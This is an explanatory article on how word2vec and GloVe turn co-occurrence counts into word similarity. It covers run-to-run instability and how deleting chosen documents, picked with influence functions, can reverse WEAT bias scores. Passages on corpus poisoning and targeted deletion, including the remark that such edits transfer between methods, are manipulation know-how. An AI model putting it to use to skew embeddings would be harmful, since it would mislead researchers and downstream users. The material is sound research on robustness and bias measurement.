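# Adversarial manipulation of word similarity in word2vec and GloVe embeddings

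## How do word2vec and GloVe turn text into word similarity?

Word2vec and GloVe are methods for building a word embedding, a table that gives each word a vector (a list of tens to hundreds of numbers) so that words with related meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published word2vec in 2013, and Pennington, Socher and Manning published *GloVe* (short for Global Vectors) in 2014. Both methods learn from which words appear near each other in text, but they use this evidence differently. Both produce static embeddings, in which a word has the same vector in every sentence, so "bank" has one vector for both river banks and savings banks. Contextual models, which include today's transformer language models, compute a different vector for a word in each sentence.

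Word2vec and GloVe derive word similarity entirely from counts of which words appear near each other in a large body of text, called a corpus, without using a dictionary or human judgements about meaning. Much of that text comes from places where almost anyone can write, such as Wikipedia and Twitter. Adding text to the corpus changes the counts, which can change which words end up close together. Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020) did this deliberately in *Humpty Dumpty*, choosing in advance which words to move and where. This technique is usually called corpus poisoning.

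Many people who use these tables never train one. The Stanford NLP Group offers GloVe vectors for download, including a set trained on 6 billion tokens (roughly, word occurrences) of Wikipedia and newswire, with a vocabulary of 400,000 words, and a set trained on 840 billion tokens of web pages, with a vocabulary of 2.2 million. *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) added two newly trained English sets because the language had changed since 2014. Static embeddings remain common, and *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2024) calls them ubiquitous in computational social science.

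### Counting neighbours

Both methods rely on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg credit this hypothesis to the linguist Zellig Harris. For example, someone who has never seen the word "rooibos" but reads about people brewing it and drinking it with milk can guess roughly what it is.

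Word2vec and GloVe define a word's context crudely, as the words within a fixed distance to its left or right, regardless of grammar. This stretch of text is called the context window, and Pennington and colleagues mostly used ten words on each side. Counting the words that appear in the window around each word in the corpus produces the co-occurrence matrix X, a square table with a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary. The entry Xᵢⱼ, called the co-occurrence count, is the number of times word j appears in the window around word i. Depending on the vocabulary and the corpus, 75–95% of the entries are zero.

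The counts are usually not whole numbers, because both methods give nearby words more weight. In the sentence "she planted tulip bulbs in wet soil", the word "soil" stands four places after "tulip". GloVe weights a pair at distance d by 1/d, so this sentence adds 1/4 to the count for "tulip" and "soil". Word2vec gets a similar effect by varying the window size at random. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) describes picking a size for each word between 1 and a set maximum, so close words are included more often than distant ones. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan give the resulting average weights in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (2015). With a maximum of five, they are 5/5, 4/5, 3/5, 2/5 and 1/5, so "soil" would count for 2/5 on average.

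Word2vec also deletes many occurrences of very common words before it forms any pairs. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, delete each occurrence of a word with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the text and t is a threshold, typically around 0.00001. A word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences. Levy and colleagues point out that deletion brings the remaining words closer together, so two words that were originally too far apart can end up in the same window.

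GloVe stores the matrix of word co-occurrence counts. Word2vec processes the text one word pair at a time without storing the matrix, but the sum of its updates depends on the same counts.

The matrix is also additive. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan et al., 2019) treats a corpus's matrix as the sum of its documents' matrices, so removing a document subtracts its counts. Adding a document adds its counts. The matrix records almost nothing about word order. For example, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contribute identical counts when the window covers words on both sides. A string of words that no one would write adds to the matrix just as a proper sentence does.

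### From counts to association

Raw counts are a poor guide to which words belong together, because "the" appears near nearly everything. The standard correction is pointwise mutual information, PMI, which compares the observed count with the count that chance would produce:

PMI(i, j) = log( Xᵢⱼ · N / (rᵢ · sⱼ) )

Here rᵢ is the total of row i, sⱼ is the total of column j, and N is the total of the whole matrix. If words i and j were unrelated, their count would be about rᵢ · sⱼ / N, and their PMI would be log 1 = 0. With logarithms to base 2, a PMI of 1 means that the pair occurs twice as often as expected by chance, and a PMI of −1 means half as often. A pair that never occurs has a PMI of log 0, which is minus infinity.

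That last case is a problem when most of the matrix is zeros, so a common variant, positive PMI (PPMI), replaces every negative value with 0. Levy and Goldberg justify this intuitively by pointing out that people easily associate "Canada" with "snow" but find it much harder to think of a word that conspicuously doesn't go with "Canada".

PMI and PPMI both overrate rare words. Suppose N is a million, word i has a row total of 1,000, and a context word has appeared only once in the corpus, next to word i. The PMI of the pair is log₂(1,000,000 / 1,000), or about 10, based on a single occurrence. A context word that appears with word i twice as often as chance, over thousands of occurrences, has a PMI of only 1.

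Each row of the PPMI matrix is already a vector that represents a word, only a very long one. To compare two rows, or any two word vectors, the usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

The dot product u · v multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of u · u. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Dividing by the lengths removes the effect of size, so doubling a vector does not change its cosine with any other vector.

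A made-up example with four context words and three rows is small enough to work out by hand. The last row is a filler word that appears equally often near every context word.

| | phone | app | soil | seed | row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| android | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| tulip | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| filler | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| column total | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 96 |

For "android" and "phone" chance predicts 16 · 24 / 96 = 4. The observed count is 8, twice as many, so the PMI to base 2 is 1. The same sum gives 1 for "android" with "app", and for "tulip" with "soil" and "seed". For the filler word chance predicts 64 · 24 / 96 = 16, which is exactly what the table holds, so its PMI is 0 everywhere. The PPMI rows are therefore

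- android: (1, 1, 0, 0)
- tulip: (0, 0, 1, 1)
- filler: (0, 0, 0, 0)

"Android" and "tulip" share no context with a positive score. Their dot product is 0, and so is their cosine similarity. (The filler row has length zero, which leaves its cosine with any other word undefined.)

With raw counts instead of PMI, the cosine between the "android" row and the filler row would be 256 / (√128 · 32), or about 0.71, and the filler word would be the nearest neighbour of both "android" and "tulip". PMI removes this artefact. A word can be similar to two unrelated words if it shares contexts with each. For example, a word with the PPMI row (1, 0, 1, 0), associated with phones and with soil, would have a similarity of 0.5 to both "android" and "tulip".

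### What word2vec optimises

A real PPMI matrix can have hundreds of thousands of columns. An embedding compresses each row into perhaps 300 numbers, which are learned through training.

Word2vec is a family of related procedures. The one in most of the attack research is skip-gram with negative sampling, SGNS. It gives every word i two vectors of the same length, a word vector wᵢ for when the word is at the centre of the window and a context vector cᵢ for when it appears in someone else's. Both start out random. For every pair (i, j) that the window turns up, training raises the dot product wᵢ · cⱼ a little. It then draws k words at random, the negative samples, and lowers the dot products of wᵢ with their context vectors, on the assumption that a random word probably does not belong there. Summed over the corpus, the quantity that training tries to maximise is

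ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ · [ log σ(wᵢ · cⱼ) + k · E( log σ(−wᵢ · cₙ) ) ]

The sums run over all words i and all context words j, and Xᵢⱼ is the co-occurrence count. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, here the probability that the pair is a real one from the text. E is the average over the random draws of a context word n. In the simplest version, the chance of drawing a word is proportional to its frequency. Mikolov and colleagues got better results by raising the frequencies to the power 3/4, which gives rare words a somewhat larger share of the draws. They recommend a k of 5 to 20 for small corpora and 2 to 5 for large ones.

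Nothing in this formula mentions PMI. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg showed that it is in there anyway. Their argument looks at one pair (i, j) and collects everything in ℓ that depends on x = wᵢ · cⱼ. The pair occurs Xᵢⱼ times in the text, and each occurrence pushes x up. It also comes up by accident among the negative samples, on average k · rᵢ · sⱼ / N times, and each of those pushes x down. What remains is

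Xᵢⱼ · log σ(x) + (k · rᵢ · sⱼ / N) · log σ(−x)

Setting the derivative to zero shows that this expression is largest when eˣ equals the ratio of the two coefficients, that is, when

wᵢ · cⱼ = log( Xᵢⱼ · N / (rᵢ · sⱼ) ) − log k = PMI(i, j) − log k

In SGNS, multiplying the matrix of word vectors by the matrix of context vectors gives the PMI matrix with the constant log k subtracted from every entry. SGNS therefore factorises this shifted matrix, meaning that it writes it as a product of smaller ones. The factorisation is implicit because the program never computes a PMI.

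The result assumes that each dot product can take its best value independently of all the others, which is true only if the vectors are long enough to reproduce the whole matrix. With 300 numbers per word and 400,000 words they are not, so training can only approximate the matrix. Levy and Goldberg describe this approximation as a weighted factorisation, in which an error on a frequent pair adds more to the loss than the same error on a rare one. The derivation also assumes that negative samples are drawn in plain proportion to frequency, although using the 3/4 power of frequency instead changes only the column term of the PMI. For pairs that never occur, the ideal value is minus infinity, which no finite vectors can reach, but Levy and colleagues note that a value like −5 adds a negligible amount to the loss.

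Levy and Goldberg trained SGNS on 1.5 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and measured the gap between the value of ℓ it reached and the best possible value. With one negative sample, the gap was 31.4% at 100 dimensions and 7.4% at 1,000. With fifteen negative samples, it was 7.8% at 100 dimensions. The shifted PMI matrix with its negative entries set to zero missed the optimum by less than 0.0001%. The shifted PMI matrix is therefore a good description of the optimum of SGNS, but a less accurate description of the short vectors that training produces. According to a newer theory of short vectors, word2vec-like models keep the strongest patterns, or top eigenmodes, of a matrix close to the PMI matrix. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) builds on this result.

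### What GloVe optimises

Pennington and colleagues started from a different observation, that ratios of co-occurrence probabilities distinguish words better than the probabilities themselves. In their example, from a corpus of 6 billion tokens, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely. The ratio was closer to 1 for "water", which is related to both words (1.36), and for "fashion", which is related to neither (0.96).

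They wanted vectors whose differences would encode such ratios. That works if the dot product wᵢ · cⱼ equals the logarithm of the probability of seeing j near i, because subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing probabilities. The probability is Xᵢⱼ / rᵢ, so its logarithm is log Xᵢⱼ − log rᵢ. The second part does not depend on j, and they replaced it with an adjustable number bᵢ attached to word i. A matching number b′ⱼ for the context word makes the two roles symmetrical. Training then minimises the squared error:

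J = Σᵢ Σⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) · ( wᵢ · cⱼ + bᵢ + b′ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ )²

The sums again run over all pairs of words in the vocabulary. The function f weights each pair by its count x, with f(x) = (x/100)^0.75 for counts below 100 and f(x) = 1 for counts of 100 or more. A pair with a count of 1 gets a weight of about 0.03, and a pair with a count of 10 gets about 0.18. Since f(0) = 0, pairs that never occur drop out of the sum, whereas SGNS learns something from them through its negative samples.

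The logarithm may be the most important part of GloVe's formula for anyone trying to shift the vectors. Raising a co-occurrence count from 1 to 10 moves the target value by as much as raising it from 1,000 to 10,000. By this measure, redefining a rare word takes less added text than redefining a common one, though f reduces the effect by giving small counts less weight.

GloVe is also closer to PMI than its derivation suggests. If one fixed bᵢ at log rᵢ and b′ⱼ at log sⱼ, the target for wᵢ · cⱼ would be the PMI minus the constant log N. GloVe learns bᵢ and b′ⱼ instead, which gives it some extra freedom, but it is still closely related to PMI. Levy and colleagues compared SGNS, GloVe and two older count-based methods, giving each a similar set of adjustable settings, and found no consistent advantage for any of them. Much of the new algorithms' apparent advantage came from choices such as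 the distance weighting and the smoothing of the negative samples.

### Two ways for words to be close

At the end of training every word has two vectors, and the two methods part ways over what to do with them. Word2vec keeps the word vector and discards the context vector. GloVe adds them together, and the sum wᵢ + cᵢ goes into the table. Pennington and colleagues did this because it gave a small boost in performance, much as averaging two noisy measurements does. Levy and colleagues noticed that it also changes what similarity means. Multiply out the dot product of two summed vectors, for words x and y, and four terms appear:

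(wₓ + cₓ) · (w_y + c_y) = [ wₓ · w_y + cₓ · c_y ] + [ wₓ · c_y + cₓ · w_y ]

The second bracket pairs a word vector with a context vector, and training ties this kind of product to the co-occurrence count. It is large when x and y appear next to each other, which is called first-order proximity. The words in "polar bear" have high first-order proximity, although their meanings are not similar. The first bracket compares vectors of the same type and is large when x and y appear with the same other words, even if they never appear together. This is second-order proximity, the kind the distributional hypothesis is about.

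Two words can have similar embeddings even if they rarely appear together. Writers seldom put "horrible" and "terrible" side by side, since one makes the other redundant, but the two words tend to describe the same things, such as weather, accidents and films. In a 100-dimensional GloVe model trained on Wikipedia, Schuster and colleagues found that the pair had a cosine similarity of 0.8 and that "terrible" was among the three words nearest to "horrible". When they ranked the vocabulary by PMI with "horrible" instead, "terrible" came 3,675th.

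A word's neighbour rank is its position when all other words are sorted by cosine similarity to a given word, with the nearest at rank 1. A word's rank depends on how many others are nearby as well as on its own similarity. If the given word has many close neighbours, a word with a cosine similarity of 0.8 may not be among the nearest twenty, but if the given word is isolated, 0.5 may be enough for rank 1. Rank is also not symmetric, since word A can be the nearest neighbour of word B while a dozen other words are closer to A than B is.

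The reason second-order proximity appears in the trained vectors is not fully settled. Levy and Goldberg's theorem covers the dot product of a word vector with a context vector, and they say they know of no formal proof that SGNS gives similar words a large dot product with each other. A good informal argument is that if two words have identical rows in the matrix, every term of the training objective that involves one has a matching term for the other, so a vector that works well for one works equally well for the other. In the android and tulip table, a fourth word with the same row as "android" would get the same PPMI vector and a similarity of 1 to it, even if the two words never occurred together.

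Schuster and colleagues tested this account on trained models. They calculated first-order and second-order scores for 250,000 pairs of common words from the Wikipedia counts, then compared these with the cosine similarities in the embeddings. GloVe's similarities correlated best with an equal mix of the two scores (0.56, against 0.47 for first-order alone and 0.53 for second-order alone). For SGNS, with scores calculated from the shifted PPMI matrix, the correlation was highest for second-order proximity alone (0.47, against 0.21 for first-order alone). This is what one would expect if GloVe's summed vectors mix both kinds of closeness and word2vec's vectors do not. However, correlations of about 0.5 leave much of the learned similarity unexplained by either score.

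The learned similarities track human judgement to a useful degree. On WordSim-353, a collection of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, Pennington and colleagues report a rank correlation with the human ratings of 0.66 for GloVe and 0.63 for skip-gram, both trained on the same 6 billion tokens. GloVe reached 0.76 with 42 billion tokens of web text. However, individual neighbours can depend on details of the training. The closest entry to "Lake Baikal" was "Great Rift Valley" in a model that Mikolov and colleagues trained with negative sampling, and "Aral Sea" in one they trained with a different method.

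### Where someone could interfere

A person could tamper with word similarity at several points between the text and a working system. Corpus poisoning changes the training text, which shifts the counts and affects every embedding later trained on that text. Editing the finished vectors bypasses the counts and changes the trained table directly. Changing the input at use time alters only the words that a working system receives, often by swapping one for a close neighbour.

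## How much do similarities change when training is repeated or documents are removed?

Word similarities change even when nobody tampers with the text. Training word2vec twice on the same file with the same settings produces different lists of nearest neighbours for many words, and the lists tend to differ more when each run uses a different sample of the documents. An attack has to change the similarities by more than this to count as a success.

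### Training twice on the same text

With the text held fixed, the randomness comes from the training procedure. Word2vec and GloVe both start from random vectors, and word2vec also randomly draws its negative samples and deletes occurrences of common words. Each run leaves the vectors in an arbitrary orientation. Rotating them all together changes their coordinates but not the cosines between them, so researchers compare which words end up near each other across runs rather than their coordinates.

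Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, define a word's stability as the percentage of its ten nearest neighbours that two embedding tables share. With more than two tables, they average over the pairs. In one example, they trained word2vec three times on the arts section of the New York Times, changing only the random start, and compared the three lists of neighbours for "international". "Metropolitan" and "national" were on all three lists, "society" was on two, and "philadelphia" and "chicago" were on one each. On average, two lists shared four of their ten words, so the stability of "international" was 40%.

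Their main experiment covered the 2,521 words that occur in all seven of their corpora: five sections of the New York Times, those sections combined, and the much larger English proceedings of the European Parliament. They trained word2vec, GloVe and a compressed PPMI matrix on each corpus, with vectors of 50 to 800 dimensions, and ran each randomised method five times. They then compared the resulting embeddings in pairs and fitted a regression to see which properties of the word, the text and the method predict stability. The regression accounted for about 30% of the variation in stability.

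Part of speech was one of the better predictors of stability. Numerals averaged 47%, verbs 31%, nouns 30% and punctuation marks 22%. Retraining on one corpus would probably give higher figures, because these averages include comparisons between embeddings trained on different corpora, which agreed much less. Within a single corpus, GloVe was the most stable method, PPMI was nearly as stable, and word2vec was much less stable.

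Word frequency was a weak predictor of stability. On a small corpus of newspaper English, rare words were less stable than common ones, but mid-frequency words varied greatly. In the main experiment, a regression on raw frequency alone explained less than 1% of the variation in stability, and removing frequency from the full regression did not change its fit.

Lee and Sun (2019), in *Understanding the Stability of Medical Concept Embeddings*, found a similar result with word2vec vectors for medical terms. The correlation between frequency and stability was only about 0.2. "Anaesthesia procedure" occurred 10,377 times in their corpus and "knee joint operation" 32 times, yet both had a stability of 0.8 across three runs. They argue that stability depends on how scattered a term's contexts are. A rare term that always appears with the same few words gets a consistent signal from very little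 text, while a common term with varied neighbours gets conflicting signals.

Unstable vectors don't always affect the system that uses them. Wendlandt and colleagues trained a part-of-speech tagger that could adjust its word2vec vectors as it learned. It changed the vectors of unstable words most, and scored 95.5%. With the vectors frozen, it scored 85.0%, and its errors were more clearly related to word stability. A system that reads neighbour lists directly from the original vectors has no second round of training to reduce the effects of instability.

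### Training on a different sample

A corpus is only a sample of what its authors wrote or might have written. In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno (2018) studied how much word similarities depend on which documents are in the corpus. They used six corpora of the kind social scientists study: two sections of the New York Times, two Reddit forums, and the opinions of two US federal appeals courts. The corpora ranged from 3,666 to 331,635 documents.

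For each corpus, they trained 50 models with each of four methods (SGNS, GloVe, PPMI and latent semantic analysis, an older method) in each of three settings. The first setting kept the documents fixed, which measures only the randomness of the method. The second shuffled their order. The third was a bootstrap, which draws documents at random with replacement until the new corpus has as many as the original, so some documents appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all.

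Shuffling added almost nothing. Bootstrapping increased the spread of the cosine similarities for every method, though less for PPMI, which already varied more than the others. (That seems to contradict Wendlandt and colleagues, who found PPMI nearly as stable as GloVe. The likely reason is that Antoniak and Mimno used a version of PPMI that deletes common words at random before counting, whereas the other version had no random step.)

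In the court opinions, the words nearest to "pregnancy" varied widely between SGNS runs on different bootstrap samples. They included "viability", "abortion" and "fetus" in one run, "incarceration", "visit" and "surgery" in another, and "stepfather", "wife" and "throat" in a third. No word appeared on all seven of the lists that Antoniak and Mimno print. For some query words, two bootstrap samples produced lists of ten with no words in common. Two researchers who each trained a single model could therefore confidently draw different conclusions about what judges associate with pregnancy.

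The variation was larger for small corpora and for long documents. Court opinions average over 2,000 words and tend to repeat words that are rare elsewhere, such as a defendant's name. Whether such a word appears in the training data can depend on a single document. Resampling individual sentences instead of whole documents reduced the variation. Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging the similarities over bootstrap samples, and they found about 20 samples to be enough.

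Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2020), in *Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages*, extended this to other languages. They drew five samples of 100,000 sentences, without replacement, from each of 26 Wikipedias and trained GloVe on every sample. Average stability ranged from 0.58% for Korean to 2.46% for Vietnamese, so a typical word had almost entirely different neighbours in each sample. These figures are far lower than those for English newspapers, partly because the samples were small and the average included every word that occurred at least five times. In a separate English test, samples that shared more sentences produced more similar neighbours.

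Burdick and colleagues found that changing the sentences and changing the random seed led to similar amounts of variation, whereas Antoniak and Mimno found that changing the documents mattered more. The results may differ because whole documents, unlike single sentences, contain those bursts of rare words. Burdick and colleagues also report that languages with many prefixes and suffixes tend to have less stable embeddings, perhaps because the evidence about a word is divided among forms like "walk", "walked" and "walking". That result is suggestive at best, because it comes from a regression on 97 grammatical properties of only 37 languages, and the regression's advantage over guessing the average was not statistically significant when it was tested on languages it had not seen.

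Better settings improve stability only up to a point. *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2026) reports that studies of word embeddings have often found that neighbour lists stop becoming more stable at around 300 dimensions. Averaging several runs helps more. In *Word Embeddings*, Rettenmeier (2020) trained over 10,000 word2vec, GloVe and fastText models on Wikipedias in seven languages (fastText is a relative of word2vec that also learns from parts of words). He reduced the instability by rotating the sets of word vectors into alignment and averaging them. He also used this method to test a supposed law of historical language change, that common words change their meaning more slowly. Critics had attributed the law to noise in the embeddings, but it still held after he reduced the noise.

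### What counts as an effect

If two ordinary runs share only four neighbours out of ten, a new neighbour that appears after someone edits the corpus is weak evidence that the edit caused it. A fair test trains several models on the original text and several on the edited text, then checks whether the difference between the groups is large compared with the variation within them. It should also include random edits of the same size for comparison, because any edit has some effect on the embeddings.

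Instability under random changes is different from vulnerability to an attacker, so a corpus could give quite stable neighbour lists and still be easy to manipulate. The stability studies can't rule that out because they didn't test deliberately chosen changes. Random variation pushes a word in a different direction each time and mostly cancels out over many runs, whereas a chosen edit pushes it the same way every time. The attacker also can't control the random seed that somebody else will use, so an edit that works only with a lucky seed is of little use.

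### The Word Embedding Association Test

The best evidence on deliberate changes to the training text comes from deleting documents, and it uses a score that combines many similarities. That score is from the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017 and modelled on a psychological test of how quickly people pair concepts. WEAT takes two groups of target words, S and T, and two groups of attribute words, A and B. In the version most relevant here, S contains science words such as "physics" and "nasa", T arts words such as "poetry" and "dance", A male words such as "he" and "son", and B female words such as "she" and "daughter".

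For a single target word c, the association is its average similarity to the words in A minus its average similarity to the words in B:

g(c) = mean over a in A of cos(c, a) − mean over b in B of cos(c, b)

A positive g(c) means that c is closer to the male words. The score for the whole test, known as the effect size, compares the two target groups:

d = ( mean over s in S of g(s) − mean over t in T of g(t) ) / std of g(c) over all c in S and T

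The denominator is the standard deviation of the associations of all the target words together. The score lies between −2 and 2, and by convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Brunet and colleagues trained GloVe vectors on 1.4 million New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007 and got an average score of 1.14 for science and arts, with a standard deviation of 0.124 across training runs. Science words were a good deal closer to male words than arts words were.

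Dividing by the standard deviation makes different tests comparable but discards the size of the underlying similarities. A score of 1.14 could come from large differences in cosine or from tiny ones that are all in the same direction.

### Predicting the effect of a deletion

Brunet and colleagues estimated how much each article contributes to that 1.14 from models they had already trained, using influence functions, a tool from robust statistics. Measuring each contribution directly would mean deleting the article, retraining and measuring again, which would take 1.4 million training runs for 1.4 million articles. Even those runs wouldn't isolate the effect of one article, because it is much smaller than the difference between two runs on identical text.

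Training stops near a minimum of the loss (the error that training tries to reduce), where the slope in every direction is zero. Deleting an article changes the loss a little, so the loss now slopes gently at the old parameters. An influence function estimates where the new minimum is by taking a single step downhill. It uses the curvature of the loss to set the length of the step, which is shorter when the loss curves more sharply.

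A matrix called the Hessian describes this curvature, with a row and a column for every parameter of the model. The New York Times GloVe model has 213,687 words, each with two vectors of 200 numbers and two adjustable constants. That makes about 86 million parameters, so its Hessian is too large to invert.

Brunet and colleagues got round this by pretending that only the word vectors wᵢ can move. They hold the context vectors cⱼ and the constants bᵢ and b′ⱼ at their trained values. The GloVe loss then splits into separate pieces, one for each word. The piece for word i, written Jᵢ, collects the weighted squared errors from row i of the counts. No piece contains more than one word vector, so moving the vector for "astronomy" has no effect on the best position for "poetry". In the Hessian, every entry that links two different words is zero. What remains is a row of small blocks down the diagonal,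 one 200 × 200 block for each word:

Hᵢ = 2 Σⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) · cⱼ cⱼᵀ

Here f is GloVe's weighting of each count, and cⱼ cⱼᵀ is the table of all products of two entries of cⱼ. With everything else fixed, finding wᵢ is a weighted least-squares problem, like fitting a line to data where some points count more than others.

The estimate for one article then takes four steps:

1. Subtract the article's co-occurrence counts from X to get the new matrix X̃.
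2. For each WEAT word i in the article, calculate the slope of Jᵢ with the old counts and with the new ones. The slope is Gᵢ(X) = 2 Σⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) · ( wᵢ · cⱼ + bᵢ + b′ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ ) · cⱼ.
3. Move the word vector to w̃ᵢ ≈ wᵢ − Hᵢ⁻¹ · ( Gᵢ(X̃) − Gᵢ(X) ).
4. Recalculate the WEAT score and subtract it from the old score.

The science and arts test has only 32 words, so each article requires solving at most 32 small systems of equations, and usually fewer. The result is the article's "differential bias", the amount it contributes to the score.

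The shortcut ignores the fact that retraining also moves the context vectors and that the curvature changes with the counts, so it had to be checked against actual retraining. It also suits deletion better than addition. The same formulas give a gradient, which shows how the score responds to a small change in each count, but the gradient is undefined wherever a count is zero, because log 0 is undefined. Adding text that makes two words co-occur for the first time therefore requires another method.

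### Random and chosen deletions

Brunet and colleagues ran the check on the New York Times and on Simple English Wikipedia, which has 29,344 articles. In addition to the science and arts test, they used a second WEAT that compares musical instruments and weapons with pleasant and unpleasant words. For each corpus and test, they averaged predictions from ten trained models to pick the articles whose removal should raise or lower the score the most. They deleted these in sets of 10 to 1,000 articles for Wikipedia and 100 to 10,000 for the New York Times, and retrained five models after each deletion.

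The predictions tracked the retrained scores closely, with an r² of at least 0.985 for every combination of corpus and test. (Here r² is the share of the variation in the retrained scores that a straight-line fit to the predictions explains.) Predictions can still be too large or too small when r² is high. When a deletion reversed the sign of the score, the method underestimated the change but still ranked the sets correctly.

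As a control, they also deleted random sets. Of 36 random sets, 2 changed the score significantly at the 5% level, about what chance would produce if random deletion had no effect. Of 40 chosen sets, 38 changed it significantly, and the other two contained only 10 articles each. On the New York Times corpus, none of the six random deletions of 10,000 articles had a significant effect, while deleting 1,000 chosen articles, or 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the GloVe score for science and arts, so that arts words became the ones closer to male words. The score fell from 1.14 to below zero, a change of more than nine times its standard deviation between ordinary runs, so retraining noise can't account for it.

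Deleting articles chosen for their effect on GloVe also affected word2vec. Brunet and colleagues trained word2vec on the same reduced corpora, using the CBOW variant, which predicts a word from its neighbours. Deleting the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the GloVe score, under 1% of the corpus, cut the word2vec score from 1.35 to 0.11. This fits with both methods learning from much the same counts, and it means an attacker may not need to know which method the victim uses.

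A method of choosing articles that needs less computation did much worse. It calculates WEAT directly from the rows of the PPMI matrix, without any training, and measures how the score changes when an article's counts are removed. It did worse even though the PPMI and GloVe scores agreed fairly well over 2,000 randomly generated word lists (r² of 0.725). The table shows how the GloVe score for science and arts on Simple Wikipedia changed when Brunet and colleagues deleted the articles that each method picked.

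| Articles deleted | Change in score, articles picked from PPMI | Change in score, articles picked by influence function |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4% | −40% |
| 30 | −23% | −57% |
| 100 | −50% | −147% |
| 300 | −67% | −187% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the score changed sign. Deleting 100 articles chosen with influence functions, about one in 300 of those in the corpus, was enough to do this. When articles were instead chosen to raise the score, deleting 10 raised it by 32% and deleting 300 raised it by 84%.

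### Which documents mattered

Most of the 50 most influential New York Times articles moved the score in the direction a human reader would expect. Those that lowered it included "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" and interviews with female doctors and scientists. Those that raised it included obituaries of male astronomers and a list of new members of the National Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men. A few were puzzling, such as a Long Island events guide that raised the score even though it mentioned an astronomy evening run by a women's science group.

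Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms for them and some of the male or female words. This can happen because of second-order proximity. If "her" appears near "telescope" in one article, and "astronomy" appears near "telescope" in others, then deleting the first article weakens the link between "her" and "astronomy" even though the two words never appear together in it. Searching a corpus for places where the test words appear together would miss such articles. Brunet and colleagues' method finds them, so it might also help someone trace harmful documents.

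A less reassuring sign about the test was that a large share of the influential articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers". In this corpus, "astronomy" is the rarest of the eight science words and "hers" is the rarest of the eight female words. Brunet and colleagues measured how far each test word shifted relative to the others after the deletions. The logarithm of a word's frequency accounted for most of the differences (r² of 0.828), with rare words moving most.

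This is compatible with the finding that frequency has little to do with stability, because Wendlandt and colleagues mostly measured how a word's neighbours vary between runs and corpora when nobody is targeting that word. Chosen deletion removes the word's evidence directly. Suppose one word appears in 2,000 articles and another in 200,000. Deleting 1,000 articles can remove half the evidence for the rare word, but at most 0.5% for the common one. A rare word with consistent contexts, like "knee joint operation", could be stable from run to run and still be easy to move.

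### Fragile meanings or a fragile score?

Each group in the science and arts test has only eight words, and WEAT gives each word the same weight however often it occurs. Moving "astronomy" and "hers" a long way therefore changes the score, even if the other 30 words hardly move. So the reversal on the New York Times partly reflects how easy the score is to change, and it doesn't show that a thousand articles accounted for the newspaper's whole association between science and men. Brunet and colleagues describe the reliance on rare words as a weakness of WEAT.

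Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, make a stronger case against WEAT. They prove that, for SGNS vectors that reproduce the PMI matrix exactly, a word with no real preference between two attribute words gets a WEAT association of zero only if the attribute words are equally frequent, because more frequent words have longer vectors. If "door" has the same dot product with "man" and with "woman", but those two vectors differ in length, its cosine similarities with them will differ. Real embeddings don't reproduce the matrix exactly, so for them the proof describes a tendency. Pairs such as "man" and "woman" usually have similar frequencies, but lists of pleasant and unpleasant words may not.

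Ethayarajh and colleagues also show that the choice of words can determine the result. "Door" is more male than "curtain" when the attributes are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "man" and "woman". Both results have the maximum effect size of 2 and a p-value of 0, partly because each group contains only one word. With only two target words, the numerator of the effect size is always exactly twice the standard deviation it is divided by, however small the differences in cosine. The significance test compares the result with every way of dividing the target words into two groups. Here there are only two ways, so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5. Lists of eight words leave much less room for manipulation, though they don't eliminate it.

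Their alternative, the relational inner product association, doesn't divide by vector length. It finds the main direction that separates pairs such as "man" and "woman" and takes the dot product of that direction with the tested word's vector. By this measure, SGNS doesn't make most words more gendered than they are in the training text, but it exaggerates the gender association of stereotyped words such as "nurse".

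WEAT is still widely used. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) calls it arguably the most popular benchmark for bias in word embeddings. As a precaution, *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) reports scores from resampled word lists, because the result can depend on which words are in them. Resampling would also reduce the influence of a single rare word like "hers".

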